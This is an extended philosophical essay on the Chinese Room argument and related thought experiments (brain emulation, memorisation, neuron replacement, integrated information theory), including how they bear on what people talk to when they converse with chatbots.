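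This saves the systems reply, but it leaves the two sides very little to disagree about. Suppose a new operator replaces the old one, copies the Chinese part onto fresh paper and burns the original. If the system is a particular collection of things, it no longer exists, although the conversation continues. If it can survive a complete change of parts, as a school can, then it is the same system because of the way its activity continues, and the woman would be the same virtual person for the same reason.

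One could still object to the word "virtual". Rapaport cites Yorick Wilks's observation that engineers can build any software as hardware, so that whether a machine counts as virtual is partly a matter of convention. Somebody could make a chip that ran only the elderly woman's program. She would presumably answer as before, and it would be odd if running on a dedicated chip stopped her from being a distinct person.

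### Hamlet in the afternoon, Othello in the evening

One objection is that different voices need not belong to different people. An actor may play both Hamlet and Othello. Hamlet isn't Othello, and the actor stands in the same relation to both, so Cole's five steps prove that the actor is neither of them. This is true, but there is still only one person, the actor. Likewise, a video game can include a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English without containing two minds.

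Cole's wording allows for this. He says that the woman and the man can't be the operator *if they are persons*, but his argument doesn't depend on their being persons. It would hold even if they were no more real than Hamlet. The conditional claim is enough to answer Searle's argument from the operator's ignorance, but it leaves open whether there is anybody besides the operator.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a long-winded bard. The easiest way for Callum to guess the queen's next move is to think about what she wants. Keeling and Street still count only two minds in the game, those of the players. Roberta's beliefs about the queen, together with Roberta's wish to keep the game going, are enough to predict everything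 the queen does. Thinking about Roberta also works when she steps out of character to complain about the rules, which the queen's desires can't explain.

In the Kornese Room, unlike in the game, we can't predict the elderly woman's answers from the operator's beliefs about her, because he has none. He isn't pretending to be her, and may not know that his symbols are words. When we say that the queen is only a part someone plays, we explain her through the player's mind, but the operator's mind can't explain the woman.

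Some other mind might be answering. The programmers could have written all the elderly woman's lines in advance, as in Block's machine, so the answers would be theirs. Or the program might emulate the brain of a single bilingual actress who improvises both the elderly woman and the young man. Then the room would contain one virtual person, and neither character would be a person. Cole's separate databases rule this out, since an actress would have to know both parts. Rapaport cautiously concludes that there are at most two minds.

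The Einstein book is harder to dismiss as a performance. Nobody wrote lines for it or invented a character, and the operator isn't acting. If anyone is playing Einstein, it can only be someone the emulation produces. But the emulation may produce replies without producing anyone who gives them. Rapaport notes that an actor who kills Polonius on stage kills nobody, but if he kisses Ophelia, he really kisses somebody. Whether emulated thinking is real like the kiss or pretended like the killing depends on whether computationalism is true.

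### What people talk to when they talk to a chatbot

Chalmers has returned to the question in "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models". According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he begins by saying that he has received hundreds of emails from people who have interacted with a language model over a long period. His candidates for what such people are talking to, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review, have close counterparts in the case of the book:

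| Candidate | With a chatbot | With the Einstein book |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, considered as an abstract function | The text of the book |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | One operator with his copy |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | One run of the book, whoever the operators are |
| Thread | The conversation, even if another model takes over | The conversation, even if a revised edition replaces the book partway |

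Chalmers rejects the model because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. These reasons also count against the unread book. He rejects the hardware because data centres in New York, Texas and California may process successive steps of one conversation, and a single processor can handle many conversations at once. Cole imagined a machine that answers as two people with separate memories, and the machines that run commercial chatbots now do this routinely.

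Chalmers himself chooses the thread. In the abstract of a talk on the paper, the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes what we talk to as virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads. He compares them with characters in the television series *Severance*, who have one set of memories at work and another at home. He credits these entities only with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Much like Cole's "if they are persons", this caution lets him ask which entity we are talking to without first settling whether it has a mind.

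The actor objection has also come back. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. The blog post *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* uses the example of a model that writes a story about Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. Nobody thinks the two characters are conscious, and the view described in the post is that the candidate for consciousness is whatever produces the text. Cole takes the opposite view, that the machine never understands but the person it realises might.

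Another post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, replies that a chatbot, unlike Frodo, responds to what we say. The post borrows Chalmers's example of the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which many machines maintain together. The cart is real, and the customer will have to pay for what is in it, but it has no mind.

Keeling and Street go further and argue that a chatbot's character may really have beliefs and desires. A language model, they say, has no coherent psychology of its own, so nobody is playing the character as Roberta plays the queen. They also distinguish the character from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users can test their predictions about the character against its replies, while two castaways asked separately what Wilson will do next would have no reason to agree. Their argument depends on interpretationism, the view that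 something has mental states if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour accurately, and they leave open whether that view is true. Interpretationism also seems to imply that Block's machine has a mind, since the easiest way to predict its replies is to treat it as his aunt.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of Chalmers's candidates. He argues that each step of a conversation is a separate event, connected to the next only by the transcript and the similarity of the models, so the impression of one continuing partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries over much more than the transcript. As it processes each new token (a word or piece of a word), it uses results stored from the earlier ones. In one fairly small model, Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to these stored results, each carrying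 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread, because those connections are lost when a second model takes over the conversation.

Birch could answer that the stored results contain nothing new, since the same model could recompute them from the transcript. But this wouldn't be true of the Einstein book, because its charges and connection strengths change as the operator works, and nobody could recover them from a list of Einstein's replies. A new operator would need the updated pages to finish the sentence, and with only the transcript would have to start again from the first page.

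## What if the emulator carries out the whole emulation in his head?

Defenders of the systems reply can say that the operator is only part of something larger while the updated pages lie on the table. In his main answer to them, Searle has the man memorise the rules and the Chinese symbols and do every calculation in his head. The man can even work outdoors, without the room. He still understands no Chinese, but now everything in the system is in him. Searle says that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

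The answer gets some support from a later idea of Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In 1998 they described Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes down what he needs to know and consults his notebook as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle can reverse the argument. If moving memories from the head onto paper preserves an ability, then moving the paper's contents into the head should preserve it too. So if the man and his papers together understood Chinese, he should understand it once he has memorized them. Since he doesn't, the man and his papers together didn't understand it either.

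But Otto can read his notebook. When he looks up a museum's address, he knows what a museum is and why he wanted to go there. The memorising man has the Chinese speaker's supposed memories only as shapes and rules, and he can't use them to want or plan anything. Memorising puts everything he had on paper into his head, but what he had on paper never gave him an understanding of Chinese. It remains open whether the original system understood Chinese even though he didn't.

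No human being could carry out the emulation of Einstein's brain in his head. On the earlier estimate, the book records the strengths of some 10^15 connections. The operator's own brain has about as many connections, and they already store everything he knows. He would need room for a second brain's worth of numbers and would have to revise them constantly. Searle can fairly suppose a man with such a memory, just as Hofstadter could fairly suppose the book, but we are guessing when we say what a man so unlike us would notice going on in his own head.

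### From the man to a part of the man

Searle's inference looks like this when we write it out:

1. The system is part of the man.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. If a man does not understand Chinese, no part of him does.
4. So the system does not understand Chinese.

Copeland argues in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that Searle needs something like step 3 and never defends it. Without it, the argument is no better than inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner hasn't. Adding step 3 makes the argument valid, but the general principle behind it is that no part of a person can do what the person can't. That principle is false, because a man can't fit into a lunchbox but one of his kidneys can.

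Copeland's own counterexample is closer to the subject. In it, fanatical researchers kidnap a man, strap him to a couch and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming his other faculties. The program proves theorems of tense logic, which deals with "it was the case that" and "it will be the case that". The man watches the formulas go in and the proofs come out on a screen, but they mean nothing to him. So a part of him can prove the theorems even though he can't.

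Searle might answer that the man can now prove them, since his cortex does, but the man denies it. If we dismiss his denial, we must also dismiss the denial that he understands Chinese from the man who has memorised the Chinese rules, and Searle's argument depends on accepting that second denial.

A better defence would keep step 3 only for understanding. Copeland's examples don't quite rule this out. In a later paper he compares the Chinese speaker with the modules in our brains that solve equations so that we can catch cricket balls. A fielder who failed mathematics at school may well have such a module, but nobody thinks the module understands what a ball is. Proving a theorem can be just as mindless. Copeland also imagines researchers inducing someone's liver to emulate a brain while it is still in the body, so that the liver would be a part that understands. But a reader who doubts that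 emulating a brain produces understanding will also doubt that the liver understands.

We can test the narrower principle on a case that Searle should accept. Suppose surgeons place the living brain of a Chinese woman in the abdomen of a man who knows no Chinese, supply it with his blood and connect it to a keyboard. She types sensible answers in Chinese. The man doesn't understand them, but something inside him does. Searle has no reason to deny this, because her neurons have whatever causal powers neurons have. If her brain counts as part of the man, step 3 is false even for understanding. If it doesn't count, because she is only a passenger, then something can be inside a man without being part of him, and Searle can't support step 1 just by saying that everything in the system is in the man.

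The woman has her own neurons, while the memorised program uses the man's and runs only because he deliberately works through it. That makes it more natural to call the program part of him. But saying that any understanding must be his because he does all the work just repeats the ownership premise, and moving the work into his head gives no argument for it.

### Implementing a mind and having one

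At the start of his 1980 article, Searle proposes testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked on the principles that the theory says all minds work on. John Haugeland objects that in the memorisation case, Searle instead asks what it would be like to implement another mind consciously within his own.

The memorising man's mind works as it always has, not on the principles of the Chinese program, and he uses it to follow the program rule by rule. If computationalists are right, someone whose mind really did run on that program would understand Chinese, and she would be as unaware of its rules as we are of our neurons' thresholds. The man can only tell us what it is like to implement the program.

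Searle says that the part of the man that handles Chinese is simply a piece of the part that handles English, and that it shuffles meaningless symbols according to rules in English. This is true of the shuffling, since the man couldn't do it without reading English. But this doesn't show that whatever depends on the shuffling must have the same character. The man's English, for example, depends on cells that can't read.

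David Cole in 1984 and Ned Block in 1998 compared the case of a man who memorises the system to multiple personality. On their view, his head would contain two persons, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese, and the man would not become identical with the system.

The comparison is useful because some patients with this condition (now called dissociative identity disorder) sincerely deny remembering things they said and did under another name. So we already have reason not to assume that one sincere denial covers everything that goes on in a head. The comparison is less useful as evidence that there could be two persons, because clinicians disagree about whether such a patient is ever more than one person whose memories and feelings have become disconnected from each other.

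The two minds would also be related differently from a patient's personalities, which exist side by side and don't carry out each other's thinking step by step. In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), a published electronic discussion, the computer scientist Donald Perlis describes Searle's brain as producing Searle's mind, which in turn produces another mind at a higher level. He compares this to a computer, whose lowest-level instructions support its machine language, which supports the language a programmer writes in. The memorising man would be doing the job of the Chinese speaker's neurons.

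### Learning Chinese like poker

The philosopher J. Christopher Maloney defends Searle by asking why anyone should count two agents here. The supposed Chinese speaker has no senses or limbs except the man's, so she reads with his eyes and writes with his hand. The man learned the Chinese rules and practised them, as he once did with poker. Nobody thinks that a man who learns poker has a separate poker player inside him, so a man who learns the Chinese rules has only picked up another skill.

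Cole took up Maloney's defence in his 1991 paper on personal identity, the one with the Chinese and Korean databases. He distinguishes persons by their memories, beliefs, desires and character, so two persons who share a body are still two. By this standard the poker player clearly is the man. He remembers at breakfast what he lost last night, he wants to win because he wants the money, and if he is cautious he probably bets cautiously. But the Chinese speaker's answers don't draw on the man's life at all. He learned to carry out the steps as he learned poker, but nobody taught him her memories as memories.

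Maloney seems right about small programs. If a man memorised Turing's instructions for playing chess, it would be far-fetched to say that he contained a second person, because the chess program has no opinions and no past to remember. An emulated Einstein would apparently have both, which is why a second subject is worth considering in his case.

The sharing of senses is also less complete than it sounds. The computer scientist Patrick Hayes, another participant in the symposium, wonders what would happen if someone asked the memorising man, in Chinese, what was in his left trouser pocket. The reply might deny all knowledge of trousers even while the man had his fingers round the keys in that pocket. In that case, the Chinese speaker would receive questions through the man's senses but not what the man felt with his fingers. Or the man's hand might reach into the pocket without his knowing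 why. Then the Chinese speaker would be using his limbs, but it would be harder to believe that there was only one agent, because the hand would be moving for a reason that wasn't the man's.

### Could he stop for a nap?

Hayes also makes a more radical objection, that the man isn't running the program at all. The man can decide to stop and take a nap, which a computer can't. Loading an instruction into a computer's processor puts it into a state that causes the right changes to follow, so the computer doesn't really read and obey its instructions as the man does. Hayes says that someone who goes through the rules consciously, wondering what they are for, is merely simulating a machine that runs the program, as programmers do when they trace their code with pencil and paper to find a bug. If so, the man's failure to understand is irrelevant to computationalism.

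This would save computationalism from the Chinese Room, but it would also mean that nobody could emulate Einstein's brain by hand, however long he kept at it, because a man with a pencil never runs a program. Block, the fourth participant, sees no reason why an implementation with a mind in it shouldn't be a real one, and he seems to be right. A computer also stops when someone unplugs it, and that doesn't show that it wasn't running its program before. An implementation should count as real if each state reliably leads to the next one the program requires, and would have led to a different one if the input had been different. A conscientious operator can meet that condition. Similarly, Cole would presumably still understand English if one of his conscious neurons could refuse to fire but never did.

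Hayes does allow one case in which the man would be running the program: he might learn the rules so thoroughly that they became automatic. Hayes imagines that when someone spoke to him in Chinese, he would fall into a kind of coma while something else took over his attention, hearing and jaw. One could test this by interrupting him in English and suggesting a coffee. If he agrees, or complains that he is trying to keep track of the rules, the man is still there. If he asks in Chinese what those strange noises are, he apparently isn't. The Chinese reply would be good evidence that one set of memories and aims had displaced another, but it would not show whether the new set belonged to anybody.

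### Searle's periscope

Stevan Harnad is the most persistent defender of Searle's reply, but he doesn't call it a proof. In his exchange with Perlis, he grants that memorising the program could logically produce a second conscious mind to which Searle had no access, but he argues that this is implausible. Nobody can prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese, yet we are right to believe that it doesn't. The theory that implies a second mind seemed reasonable, but Harnad counts this incredible consequence against it. He also rejects the suggestion that Searle might understand Chinese unconsciously, because unconscious understanding must at least be capable of becoming conscious, and Searle's wouldn't be.

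Perlis replies that the incredible consequence is just what the theory claims. Anyone who can't believe the theory when it is applied to the memorising man presumably couldn't believe it before, and the example gives everyone else no new reason to doubt it. Perlis calls the man a distraction and suggests using an ordinary computer instead, where the argument would be just as weak.

Harnad thinks the man does contribute something, because he is a witness. Normally nobody can look into another mind. But if understanding Chinese is just running a certain program, Searle can run it himself and report what he finds. Harnad calls this Searle's periscope. In *Minds, Brains and Turing* (2012), he asks how Searle could know what to report. As with Zinbiel's two slots, the question whether he understands Chinese would get opposite answers in Chinese and in English. Harnad believes the English answer.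 He argues that Searle lacks the feeling of understanding Chinese, and that only Searle can know whether he has it.

That is a good reason to believe what Searle says about himself. But if only Searle can know whether he has the feeling, then only the Chinese speaker, if there is one, can know whether she has it, and Searle is in no better position than the rest of us to say that she doesn't. The periscope would give a view of her mind only if her mind had to be his, which is the point in dispute.

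Harnad counters that insisting on a virtual understanding after Searle's testimony erases the difference between having a mind and being interpretable as if one had a mind. By that standard, he says, a simulated fire would be a real fire. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks the Chinese replies prove that someone understands them, but Perlis doesn't think that. He says repeatedly that he is attacking a supposed disproof of computationalism, not offering a proof of it, and on that narrower point his argument is stronger than Harnad's.

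In *L'argument de La Chambre Chinoise de Searle*, a more recent set of course notes in French, Harnad still says that memorisation decisively refutes the idea that merely combining pieces of symbol manipulation could produce understanding of meaning. In his view, this counts only against the claim that thinking is nothing but computation. It does not rule out hybrid systems, or robots that learn what words mean by interacting with things in the world. He also thinks Searle went too far in concluding that a machine would have to duplicate the causal powers of a brain.

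Harnad also says that the systems reply had one sound intuition, that understanding may well be a property of a whole system, though not of one that only manipulates symbols. This concession makes the memorisation story less important than he suggests. If a whole system can understand, one participant's ignorance doesn't rule that out, even if the participant does much of the work. On Harnad's view, a system that only manipulates symbols can't understand because symbols without any connection to the world have no meaning of their own, which he argues separately.

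### An understanding that leaves no trace

Roger Penrose, who used his room the size of India to press his objection, doubts that the operator's work could produce an understanding "whose presence does not impinge in any way upon his own consciousness". The memorisation case makes this more striking, because the understanding would be in the man's own head, supported by thoughts he is consciously thinking, and he would still not notice it.

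This is certainly strange, but strangeness counts as evidence against a theory only if the theory led us to expect something else. People who believe in a virtual person and people who don't both expect the man to notice only symbols and rules, because those are all he deals with, so his noticing nothing else favours neither side. If he suddenly felt homesick for Shanghai, both would be surprised, and it would suggest that the program was affecting him in some way besides the steps he had agreed to carry out.

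In 2005 Christian Kaernbach reported an experimental test of the virtual mind theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the results as negative. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a small arithmetic in which adding and multiplying never lead outside a fixed set of numbers. In a field with five members, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then start again, so 3 + 4 = 2. Kaernbach used letters instead of numbers. If A to E stood for 0 to 4, a participant would learn only that D and E give C. Participants worked from a table at first and eventually from memory, as Searle's man does. A control group knew what the letters meant.

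The uninformed participants mastered the rules but didn't report any knowledge of their meaning. Kaernbach compared the pattern of their reaction times with the control group's to check whether some part of them was doing arithmetic without their knowing it. The patterns were quite similar, but he could explain this by how much people had to hold in memory and by how one response prepared the next, both of which depend only on handling the letters. He found no evidence of hidden knowledge about numbers.

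The experiment supports Searle's claim that people can learn to follow rules for symbols without learning what the symbols mean. But it could not have detected a second mind. No computationalist holds that a few rules for combining letters are enough to produce one, so the theory under test didn't predict one. Even in a case where the theory did predict a second mind, the measurements would be hard to interpret. If a man were emulating Einstein in his head, difficult questions might take him longer than easy ones, because the emulated brain would go through more steps before it answered. But both sides agree about those steps, and they would take him just as long whether or not the emulated brain understood anything.

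### Two subjects in one head

Split-brain patients are a real case in which people argue about how many subjects one head contains. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. If experimenters then show a picture of a spoon only to the right half, the patient may say that he saw nothing, while his left hand picks out a spoon from a row of objects hidden behind a screen. His denial is sincere, but something in his head has recognised the spoon. Some philosophers conclude that there are two subjects, and others that there is one whose experience is divided.

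Similar evidence could show that the memorising man's head contained two sets of memories and aims. We could tell him a secret in English and see whether the Chinese replies ever draw on it. We could also make him forget some of the rules and see whether the Chinese speaker loses some memories of her childhood while he keeps all of his. Her aims might conflict with his too. If he announced that he was giving up the job for good, the Chinese replies might include a plea to the people outside to change his mind, which he would write out without understanding it. Results like these would refute Maloney's suggestion that the man has merely acquired a skill.

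The tests wouldn't show that the second set belonged to a subject. A man who had memorised all of Block's stored conversations would pass many of them, because he could find the right plea in memory and write it down without anyone in his head pleading.

Both halves of the epileptic patient's brain are living human cortex, which we already believe can support a subject, so the only doubt is how many subjects there are. That question is easier for the memorising man, because if there is a Chinese speaker, she is someone other than him. The harder question is whether the steps he performs can support a subject at all, and he can't answer it by looking inward. We would first need an account of what makes a process in an ordinary brain a case of understanding, supported by evidence from people who can tell us what they understand. Then we would have to find out whether his steps fit that account.

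## Does an emulated brain understand and feel, or only behave as if it did?

Searle holds that neurons produce understanding through their causal powers, much as glands produce milk. If he is right, an emulation could match every step in Einstein's brain and still lack a mind, because whatever carried out the steps lacked those powers. He defends this view in his 1980 article against people who proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain one neuron firing at a time, a case very close to the book of Einstein's brain.

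### Pipes in place of synapses

Searle finds this an odd proposal from supporters of AI, since he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that we could understand the mind without finding out how the brain works. He then changes the room so that the man operates a large set of water pipes, in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and once he has set them all, the answer comes out at the far end.

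Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks the two together don't understand it either, since the man could go through all the firings in his imagination. The pipes copy the formal structure of the firings, meaning their pattern and order, but leave out the brain's causal properties, above all its ability to produce mental states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument now has a different basis. In the original room, Searle relied on the man's ignorance of Chinese, but here the man only turns taps, and the argument relies on our feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who died in 1716, appealed to a similar feeling when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. But a visitor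 to an enlarged brain would find only squirts of chemicals, even though brains do perceive things.

Searle offers the pipes as proof that a system can have the brain's formal properties without its causal powers. The proof works only if we already know the pipes understand nothing. He also doesn't say what the causal powers are. He says that whether other materials have them is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll, and he allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. But if we don't know which properties of neurons matter, we can't be sure pipes lack them.

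### Storms and sums

Many people find another of Searle's arguments more persuasive. He points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn the neighbourhood down, or a simulated rainstorm to drench us, and asks why anyone would suppose that a simulation of understanding understands. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle separates the question of whether the mind is a program from whether a computer can simulate the brain, so he can grant that the simulation is perfect without granting that it understands.

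The comparison does illustrate a point Jack Copeland makes, that a simulation doesn't necessarily have the properties of what it simulates. But Copeland accuses Searle of making the reverse mistake, by reasoning that a network of neurons doesn't understand Chinese because the operator simulating it doesn't. If that reasoning were valid, no Chinese speaker's brain could understand Chinese, because the operator could simulate that brain too.

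Some things really happen when a computer simulates them, like the game on the emulated console. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator and we enter 7 × 8, it displays 56, and we can use the answer to order floor tiles. In the encyclopedia's less clear examples, people with artificial legs walk, and an artificial heart seems to be a heart made from other materials.

To tell the cases apart, David Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is a real instance of it if being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. He calls such a property an organisational invariant. Multiplying is an organisational invariant, but being a storm isn't, because a storm needs moving air.

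The rule gives us a question to ask about a mind but not the answer, which may differ for understanding and for feeling. Storing a fact and using it later looks very much like calculating. Pain is harder to classify, because we can describe everything pain makes someone do and still wonder whether we have left out how it feels. Searle links understanding to consciousness, so for him an emulation that feels nothing doesn't understand anything either. Someone who rejects that link could say that an emulated Einstein understands why light bends near the sun without having any conscious experience.

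The calculator example would not change Searle's mind. He says that his adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and that a computer which types 4 when asked for 2 plus 2 has no idea that "4" means 4. He can therefore consistently agree that the laptop multiplies but deny that it thinks about numbers. But this also means that the storm comparison can't settle the question, because we would already have to know whether thinking is more like raining or more like multiplying.

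The encyclopedia also raises a problem about evolution. On Searle's view, a system of pipes could do everything a Chinese speaker does without understanding anything. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it could not have favoured animals that understand over animals that only behave as if they did. Searle could reply that evolution had only neurons to work with, and that understanding comes with neurons as redness comes with blood. That would explain why we understand things, but it would also mean that understanding them doesn't help us survive.

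### A nation on the telephone

In 1978, Ned Block published the best-known test of our intuitions about feeling. He imagined the population of China doing the work of neurons. Each citizen has a list of phone numbers. Some citizens start by calling everyone on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls everyone on their own list. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. If the lists are right, that pattern matches the way neurons fire in someone who is in pain.

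Block was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. A functionalist apparently has to say that the nation is in pain even if no citizen is, which many readers find absurd. China had about a billion people then and a brain has nearly a hundred billion neurons, so each citizen would have to stand in for roughly a hundred neurons, but Block could imagine a bigger country.

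Chalmers (1995) replies in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that it seems just as absurd that 10^11 neurons should produce consciousness, and yet they do. If we had never met a conscious being made of cells, we would presumably laugh at the idea. He thinks that citing intuitions on both sides will never settle the question, so he looks for an argument that doesn't depend on how odd the nation seems.

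### One neuron at a time

Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences, provided they are in corresponding states. To specify a functional organisation, we list a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs, but not what the components are made of. The systems must be in corresponding states because two people with the same functional organisation can have different experiences if one is awake and the other is asleep.

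He assumes for the sake of argument that the principle is false and that a robot with silicon chips organised like his neurons has no experience at all. Then he imagines turning himself into the robot.

1. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to the same signals and sends the same signals on.
2. They replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly. They continue until there are only chips.
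3. The organisation stays the same throughout, so at every stage he behaves and talks as he would have done anyway.
4. If the robot at the end has no experience, then his experience must either vanish suddenly along the way or fade.
5. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, removes a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it fades, there is someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who is conscious but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Joe watches a basketball game and exclaims at the bright red uniforms, but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache and has the mildest of twinges.
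7. Joe is attentive and rational, and nothing in his brain is malfunctioning. It is very implausible that such a person could be so badly mistaken about his own experience.
8. So the experience probably doesn't vanish or fade, and the robot is conscious.

Chalmers applies the same reasoning to the man with the book. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person, or demon, instead of a chip. The demons then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one demon does all the work. Chalmers concludes that the system has experiences if its causal organisation survives, "even if it is only among a system of marks on paper", but he doesn't expect the demon to have those experiences.

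A second argument concerns what the experiences are like. Suppose the robot is conscious but sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Ten replacements, each of a tenth of the brain, would turn Chalmers into the robot, and at least one of them must change the colour noticeably. Surgeons install the chips for that tenth as a backup, with a switch. Each time someone flips the switch, the colour Chalmers sees when he looks at the apple on his desk changes, but he keeps working and notices nothing, because his brain's organisation is the same either way. He finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe. He adds that molecules in our brains change all the time, so if such changes could alter our experiences without our noticing, this might be happening to us now.

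Both arguments depend on the premise that a rational, attentive person would notice a change in their own experience. The evidence for this comes from people with ordinary brains, and nobody has ever met someone whose brain is half silicon. Anyone who distrusts the robot's reports that it sees red will want to know why Joe's are more reliable, since the same organisation produces both. Chalmers would answer that Joe, unlike the supposed robot, is conscious. But if chips can produce the words "bright red" without the experience, it is not surprising that Joe, who depends on chips for half his vision, says them too.

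Doing the experiment wouldn't settle whether the subject's experience changes. Chalmers expects the subject to report a constant red, and expects this evidence to be hard to dispute. But the chips guarantee that report whether or not the experience changes, so it can't be evidence either way. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue that the second argument equivocates. A related doubt concerns memory. To notice that the apple has turned blue, the subject would have to compare it with a memory of red, and the switch might alter that memory too.

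Chalmers claims only that the principle is harder to deny than people had thought, and that seems right. The principle is also weaker than it may sound. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could hold even if only systems made of neurons, glia and the like were conscious, since the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the required organisation. That makes the last stage, with the demon, the most doubtful. A chip works at the same time as the neurons around it, but the single demon does everything in turn, and one mark on the paper affects another only because he reads the first before he writes the second. Somebody could therefore accept the argument for chips but deny that the marks have a brain's causal organisation.

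### Going blind without being able to say so

People had discussed replacing neurons with chips long before Chalmers. In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn used the idea to make fun of Searle's appeal to the brain's causal powers. He suggested that, on Searle's view, a patient whose neurons were being replaced would keep talking exactly as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it.

Searle imagined the replacement from the patient's side in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage that Chalmers quotes. As the chips go in, you find that you are going blind. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you can't see anything, but you hear your voice say, outside your control, that you see a red object. Your experience shrinks to nothing, and nobody can tell from your behavior.

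In this story the patient knows that he is going blind but can't say so. He has no false beliefs about his experience, so Searle avoids the problem of Joe. Chalmers objects that nothing in the brain could correspond to the patient's knowledge. The remaining neurons receive the same signals and fire as they would in a man enjoying a basketball game, so they can't also be the basis of the patient's horror at going blind. Searle surely doesn't think the chips are horrified, since the point of the story is that they have no mental states.

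I think this is a good objection to the story as Searle tells it. He thinks the brain causes our thoughts, so he needs a difference in the brain to explain such a large difference in what the man is thinking, and his story rules that out. He would do better to accept Joe's case. He could say that as the chips go in, the patient loses some of his beliefs along with his experience, so that when the voice says "bright red", there is less and less of a person to be mistaken. Searle also considers a patient who gradually becomes paralysed, but in that case the chips don't do what the neurons did, so it has no bearing on a perfect emulation.

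### A theory that looks at the wiring

According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. This quantity, called Φ (phi), is roughly how much cutting the system in two at its weakest point would change what we can infer from its present state about its past and future.

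Suppose two lamps each copy the other's last state every second. If we replace the signal from either lamp with coin tosses, we can no longer work out what the other will do, so the pair has some integration. If instead lamp A controls lamp B but B has no effect on A, there is no connection from B to A to cut, so Φ for the pair is zero. In a brain, signals constantly travel back to where they came from, and supporters of IIT expect some large part of it to have a very high Φ.

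Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, discuss a 2024 paper in which Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues compare a small network of on-off units with a simple computer that simulates it. The computer reproduces the network's function completely, but according to IIT the two do not have the same experience. The computer's wiring is the same whatever program it runs. So if IIT is right, a computer could emulate every neuron in Einstein's brain and have no more of his experience than when it runs any other program. Chips wired to one another like neurons might have more of it, since the theory doesn't require living cells.

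Under IIT, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ can be conscious. The operator's brain is highly integrated, and only a pencil connects it to the book, so by this rule the operator is conscious and the larger system isn't. The citizens of Block's nation likewise prevent the nation from being conscious. But if the telephones made the nation more integrated than any citizen's brain, the citizens would all lose consciousness, though they would presumably still operate the telephones.

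When Chalmers's tiny people double up on their tasks, IIT implies that the experience diminishes although the reports don't change. Anyone who was reluctant to accept the case of Joe will find this hard to accept too. Supporters can reply that we should trust the best theory of consciousness over reports, but then IIT needs strong evidence, and it remains controversial. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience.

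### Does it have to be alive?

Searle called his position biological naturalism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a version of it in 2025, in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism". Kanai and Ma summarise it as the claim that consciousness may require the causal powers of living tissue, such as metabolism, cell membranes, neurotransmitters, or an organism's self-maintenance.

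Seth's version is more specific than Searle's. Computer designers deliberately separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. A brain has no such separation, where a neuron's activity changes its own structure and uses energy that it must replace. Seth also regards the brain as an organ for keeping a body alive. It predicts and controls things like temperature and blood sugar, and he thinks our most basic feelings may arise from this.

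We could add pages for blood sugar and body temperature to the book of Einstein's brain, and the operator could update them along with the neurons. The emulated Einstein would then say he was hungry at the right times. But nothing in the room would use up sugar, and nothing would starve if the blood sugar number fell to zero. As with the storm, simulating metabolism doesn't make it happen. If feeling depends on metabolism, the emulated Einstein doesn't feel hunger or anything else.

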